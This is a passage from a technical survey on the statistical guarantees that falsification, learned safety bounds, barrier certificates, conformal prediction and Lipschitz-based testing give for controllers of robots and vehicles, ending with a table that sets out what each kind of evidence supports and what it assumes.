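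Chen and colleagues prove a much weaker result for bounds made of several flat boundaries. With three boundaries, as in their robot example, and the same numbers of features and snapshots, their formula gives an uninformative limit of more than 100 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. Snapshots from the same journey resemble each other, so 1,500 snapshots from 15 journeys carry far less information than 1,500 from separate journeys.

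The loop creates another difficulty because the theorem takes the negative snapshots as given, which is true only in the first round, when the falsifier searches without a learned bound. From the second round on, it searches inside a bound that depends on the positive snapshots, so the negative snapshots depend on them too. Chen and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the dividing point between regions, which their program also adjusts to the data. They suggest choosing it with one batch of data and fitting the final bound with another. The same split would work for the negative snapshots, but the final bound would then need another search.

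Chen and colleagues treat the controller as verified once the falsifier finds no failing run, but the theorem does not support this. The theorem limits how often drivers will leave the bound. The only evidence that the controller is safe with drivers who stay inside the bound comes from the search, and the falsifier could have missed a crash with such a driver.

The limit is also for a single snapshot, and a run contains many. A ten-second lane change sampled ten times a second has 100 snapshots. If each can have a 1.3 per cent chance of falling outside the bound, the theorem does not rule out that most lane changes contain such a snapshot. The engineer has to test whole lane changes to make a claim about them.

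### Certificates learned from trajectories

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the number of parameters no longer limits how many examples can determine the result. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) instead count the examples that determined the result in a training run. They train a barrier certificate on complete trajectories, without using the system's equations. Suppose 30 of 1,000 trajectories would have produced the same network on their own. The network meets the certificate's conditions on the other 970 without having needed those trajectories, so they are almost as good as fresh tests. Reducing the training set to such a subset is called compression, and a smaller subset gives a stronger guarantee.

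Their program builds the subset during training. At each step it normally adjusts the network to reduce the worst violation within the subset. It adds a trajectory from outside only if that trajectory's loss is at least as large and reducing it would require a conflicting adjustment. If the network still violates some trajectories at the end, the program removes the subset from the training data and trains again, but the removed trajectories still count against the guarantee.

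The table compares this with a direct test, which counts the trajectories that enter the unsafe set. Each result uses 1,000 trajectories and has a confidence of 99.999 per cent.

| System | Limit with a certificate | Time | Limit from a direct test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 4.4% | 7,490 s | 1.1% | 6 s |
| Eight state variables | 1.9% | 0.3 s | 1.1% | 2 s |
| Two state variables, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 32,360 s | 3.8% | 4 s |

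If the engineer only wants to know how often the system fails, the direct test is better. In the last system, about 1.3 per cent of new trajectories were unsafe, and the certificate's limit was about 30 times that rate. But the certificate also gives a boundary between safe and unsafe states, which may later help in designing a controller. If simulations are easy to run, the engineer can also freeze the trained network and check it on 1,000 fresh trajectories. If all of them satisfy its conditions, the limit is 1.1 per cent. Compression is more useful when trajectories are hard to obtain and none can be spared for testing.

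The guarantee covers the condition on how the certificate changes along a trajectory. Rickard and colleagues check the certificate's sign at a dense set of initial and unsafe states, which leaves small gaps that a solver could close.

The system could also enter an unsafe state between two recorded instants of a trajectory. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) accounts for this by tightening the condition on the certificate's rate of change. The added margin is the longest time between recorded instants multiplied by a factor that depends on how fast the system and the certificate can change. On a jet-engine model with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave a limit of 1.5 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

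### When the bound changes the controller

These guarantees all assume that later runs come from the same distribution as the data. That assumption fails if the engineer uses the bound to redesign the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for bounds on the error of a learned model. The controller keeps a safety margin as large as the error bound, so changing the bound changes the controller, which then visits different states, where the model's errors are different.

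The bound comes from conformal prediction. The engineer runs the system n times, records the largest model error in each run, and sorts them from smallest to largest. To cover 90 per cent of new runs, the engineer sets the bound to the error in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 200 runs, this is the 181st smallest. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201 among the 201 errors, so it is within the bound at least 90 per cent of the time. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

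Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which the new controller makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the control input u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so a positive input lowers x instead of raising it. The original controller always applies an input of −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. In runs of two seconds, the 90 per cent bound on the model error is about 1.34.

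The new controller is meant to protect the system against errors of that size. The model predicts that a large positive input will keep x above zero, but applying one drives x below zero. Every run becomes unsafe, with a model error above 1.34. The bound was correct for the controller that produced the data, but it does not hold for the new controller that relies on it.

The proposed remedy is to change the controller in rounds, measure the errors again each round, and add an allowance for the effect of the next change. Let r be the current margin, q the newly measured bound, and κ the most that the error in any run can change when the margin changes by 1. The new margin must be at least q plus κ times the size of the change in the margin. With made-up values of r = 2.75, q = 2.3 and κ = 0.3, the smallest margin that works is about 2.404, because 2.3 + 0.3 × (2.75 − 2.404) ≈ 2.404.

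The test used a simulated robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles, with 200 runs in each round to measure the errors. The margin was meant to cover the model error in 90 per cent of runs. A margin measured once and never updated covered it in 66.8 per cent of runs, one updated each round without an allowance in 87.2 per cent, and one updated each round with the allowance in 99.8 per cent. Every run was safe with all three methods, so in this maze the allowance restored the guarantee but did not prevent any collisions.

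The guarantee depends on κ. The value given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it may be too large to use, and an estimate from data may be too small. Each round also has a 5 per cent chance of producing an invalid margin. Over the 20 rounds of the maze experiment, these chances could add up to 100 per cent, so the theorem does not guarantee that all 20 margins were valid.

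If the refinement loop repairs the controller, a test that found no violations by the old controller puts no limit on violations by the repaired one, even if the repair looks small.

### Covering the gaps between tests

Tests can rule out all violations if the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much robustness can change per unit of distance between inputs. Corso and colleagues describe dispersion, the radius of the largest ball of inputs that contains no test. If the lowest robustness in the tests exceeds L times the dispersion, no violation exists. The reasoning is the same as for Preciado's grid of states.

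For the braking car, we know from the formula that the stopping distance grows by at most 10.2 metres for each extra metre per second of speed, and by at most 5.1 metres for each 0.01 drop in friction. With these limits, a grid of 45 speeds and 43 friction values, about 1,900 simulations, is enough to prove that the car always stops within 160 metres. Proving a bound of 153 metres with an even grid would take about 10 million simulations, because the true maximum, 152.9 metres, is so close to the bound. A refinement loop aims for tight bounds, so an even grid suits it poorly. A grid that is fine only near the longest stops would need far fewer simulations.

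The larger obstacle is the number of dimensions. At one simulation per second, a grid with ten values per dimension takes under three hours in four dimensions (10⁴ points) and 317 years in ten (10¹⁰ points). Inputs can also lie farther from the nearest grid point. If every dimension is scaled to run from 0 to 1, that distance is at most 0.10 in four dimensions and 0.16 in ten. Keeping the maximum at 0.10 in ten dimensions takes 16 values per dimension and about 10¹² simulations.

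This growth also occurs with random samples. Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that uses Lipschitz constants to show that a system is always safe, rather than safe in most runs. The earlier method needed 257,149 samples for the jet engine, which has two state variables. For a system with four, they calculate that its confidence would be practically zero even with 10¹⁹ samples.

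The Lipschitz constant can be hard to find. An estimate from simulations may be too low, because the steepest change may lie between the simulated inputs. If a tiny change in the throttle makes the gearbox shift earlier, robustness can jump, in which case no Lipschitz constant exists.

### Claims and their assumptions

A limit from random tests can be adjusted if operating conditions change in a known way. Suppose slippery roads made up 1 per cent of the test runs but make up 10 per cent of winter driving. Violations on those roads could become ten times as common, so a limit of 0.2 per cent becomes 2 per cent. In general, if no input becomes more than c times as common, the limit grows by at most a factor of c. The tests give no limit for conditions that never occurred in them, such as ice with a friction of 0.1.

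The claim needs a separate margin for simulator error. If the real car never takes more than 5 metres longer to stop than the simulated one, the engineer can test a bound of 148 metres in the simulator and claim 153 metres for the real car. If the 5-metre margin holds in only 99 per cent of runs, the engineer has to add the remaining 1 per cent to the limit on the violation rate.

| Evidence | What the engineer can claim | What has to be true |
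|---|---|---|
| A falsifier found no violation | The inputs it tried are harmless in the simulator | The program evaluates each trace correctly |
| The falsifier also found most planted violations | A violation of a similar kind is unlikely | Real violations are no harder to find than the planted ones |
| N fresh random tests of a frozen envelope were clean | The violation probability is below about 3/N, at 95% confidence | The tests are independent and follow the operating distribution |
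| Part-X gave an interval | The violating share of the input space is probably within it | The fitted models are accurate between simulations; zero does not mean impossible |
| A convex fit contains all recorded snapshots | At most a share ε of new snapshots will fall outside | Snapshots are independent, new ones come from the same distribution, and the negative data do not depend on them |
| A certificate depends on few of its training trajectories | A new trajectory will violate it with probability at most ε | Trajectories are independent and the system does not change |
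| A conformal bound includes an allowance for a new controller | The model error stays within the margin in, say, 90% of runs | Starting states follow the same distribution and κ is large enough |
| Tests cover the input space closely enough | No permitted input violates the envelope in the simulator | The Lipschitz constant is valid and robustness has no jumps |
| A solver proved the envelope | No violation exists in the model, within the region checked | The equations and the range of disturbances are right |
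| Any of these, for the real machine | The same claim, with a wider bound | The simulator's or model's error is smaller than the added margin |
| Random tests, after conditions change | The old limit multiplied by c | No input has become more than c times as common |
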